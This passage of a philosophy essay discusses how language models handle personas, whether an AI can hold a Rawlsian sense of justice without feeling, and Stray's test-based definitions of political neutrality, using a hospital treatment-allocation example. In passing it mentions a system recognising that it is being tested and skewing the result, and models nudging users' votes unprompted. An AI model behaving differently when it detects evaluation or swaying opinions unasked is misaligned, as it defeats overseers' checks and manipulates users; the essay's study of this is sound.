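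A persona's label alone can have almost no effect on a language model's answers, or far too much. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing the whole description of a respondent's identity moved the opinions predicted by one version of Mistral-7B by only 3.9 per cent of the model's total error. Its predictions for different personas varied slightly but were about equally wrong. In *Personas Are Not People* (2026), by contrast, personas described as distrustful, neutral or trusting gave ratings close to 2, 3 and 4 respectively on every theme. Adding one sentence to the prompt reversed five of the six measured interactions between factors.

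The Mistral result complicates Neuman's proposal to test whether verdicts stay the same when identities change. A model that ignored every description of a person would pass that test but would be useless for finding out how things look to anyone. A judge from everywhere has to consider who people are when working out what is at stake for them, but disregard it when deciding whose stake counts. Researchers would need to test these abilities separately, because lacking one could raise a model's score on the other.

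Even an accurate impersonation wouldn't fully replace a conversation. Neuman argues that a government can't meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say, and calls this "technocratic ventriloquism". The woman downstairs can tell the chair that he has misunderstood her, but he would learn very little if a model playing her raised no objection.

### A sense of justice without feeling

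The chair may still feel uneasy about taking advice on what people are owed from something that has never felt anything. The worry could be about what the model knows, or about whether it can be committed to justice at all.

For Rawls, people have a sense of justice if they can understand the principles of justice, apply them, and normally want to act *from* them, not merely in accordance with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that none of this requires sentience, which is usually understood as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Understanding and applying principles are intellectual abilities that an examiner could test. Acting from principles is harder to separate from feeling, because it seems to require the right kind of motive.

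Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask why Rawls wanted this motive. He was worried about citizens who keep to fair terms while it suits them but would abandon those terms as soon as they had the power to. These citizens are dangerous because nobody can rely on them, whatever they feel. An AI system could therefore meet the requirement by keeping to the principles in every situation, even when breaking them would serve its ends, and its developers might be able to train it to do this without giving it any feelings.

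One objection is that behaviour can never show whether a system acts from a principle or only in accordance with it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that people can't prove this about themselves either, as Kant observed. AI systems may be easier to check than people. Researchers can put the same system in the majority and then in the minority, see whether its judgement changes, and look inside it for what produced the judgement. The disputes between roommates were a test of roughly this kind, and both models' verdicts depended heavily on which side belonged to whom. Such tests could mislead if the system recognises that it is being tested. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't believe that current systems have a sense of justice.

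Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, agrees that a system might have its own ethics without being conscious, but argues that besides being reliable, it must work out for itself which principles to follow, intend to do what is right according to them, and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. If it only follows constraints that engineers trained into it, the ethics belongs to the engineers. On this view, the training that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have in mind might produce only a dependable tool. Lu denies that current language models reason morally, and leaves open whether full moral agency and responsibility require consciousness.

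Where the principles came from seems less important than Lu suggests. Rawls's citizens learn theirs at school, and nobody says that their sense of justice belongs to their teachers. Lu's comparison with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, also causes some difficulty. Lu uses AlphaGo as the example of a system whose skill is its own, but it learned by being rewarded for winning, and Lu doesn't count a military drone's learning from rewards as moral reflection.

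The demand that a judge be able to revise its principles is harder to dismiss. If Ben-Moshe's slaveholder had been perfectly reliable, he would have gone on being fair only to other slaveholders. He changed through learning and imagination, and a model without experience is capable of the learning. It is an open question whether it could find a fault in its principles without the imagination, though the writings of former slaves and abolitionists might help it a good deal.

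A judge also needs more than a sense of justice to know who is worst off. A system could be firmly committed to helping the worst-off patients first and still pick the wrong list because it underrated chronic pain. As long as the chair keeps the vote, he needs accurate and even-handed advice more than an advisor with a sense of justice. The hospital would have much more reason to require a sense of justice in a system that cast the vote itself.

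### Taking no side, or satisfying every side

People already ask models contested questions every day, so developers can't wait for philosophers to settle this. They need a definition of neutrality they can test.

Under one definition, a neutral model takes no side, so talking to it leaves people's opinions where they were. To meet this definition, a developer would survey people before and after a conversation and adjust the model until the average change was zero. The change isn't zero by default. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter and colleagues found that conversations with several models moved people up to two percentage points towards voting for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade them.

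Stray thinks zero is the wrong target. People ought to change their minds when they hear a good argument, and a model that had to prevent this would hide good arguments or lie. If the patients' reports ought to convince the chair that chronic pain is worse than he thought, such a model would have to tone them down. Asking a model to stick to the facts doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to choose which facts to include, and a selection of true facts can easily mislead people.

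Stray's alternative is that a neutral answer should be acceptable to every side. The developer surveys people on each side and asks whether the answer fairly includes their view, among others, which is different from asking whether they agree with it. The best answer is the one with the highest approval that all sides share equally. Suppose the model drafts three summaries of the hospital's choice, and the patients respond as follows (the figures are invented):

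| Summary | Approval on the pain list | Approval on the hearing list |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% |
| B | 55% | 55% |
| C | 20% | 20% |

Stray's rule selects B. Summary A has the same average approval, but it leaves most of the hearing list feeling misrepresented.

This test doesn't require the model to know what either condition is like. People with each condition judge whether the model has described it fairly, and the woman who complained that the questionnaire ignored tiredness could give the summary a lower score if it did the same. If a developer trained the model only for zero change in opinion, her complaint would influence the training only if it happened to affect the measured change.

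Somebody still has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five, and so short a list could easily leave out patients whom no doctor referred. In bitter disputes, each side tends to see even careful reporting as hostile, so the highest approval rate that all sides share might be as low as 20 per cent. To avoid endless surveys, Stray suggests training a model to predict what each side would say. But a model that describes blindness as sighted people imagine it may also predict that blind people will approve of the description, so developers would have to keep checking its predictions with the people concerned.

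Patients on both lists might also approve of an inaccurate summary, such as one that exaggerates both conditions. If it exaggerates one more than the other, it could mislead the chair just as his own uneven ignorance did. The patients with both conditions are again the best people to ask whether the summary gets the comparison right. Stray's rule also applies only to how a model describes a disagreement. The chair can reasonably hope for a summary that patients on both lists accept, but he can't expect them all to accept his vote, because one list will go without treatment.
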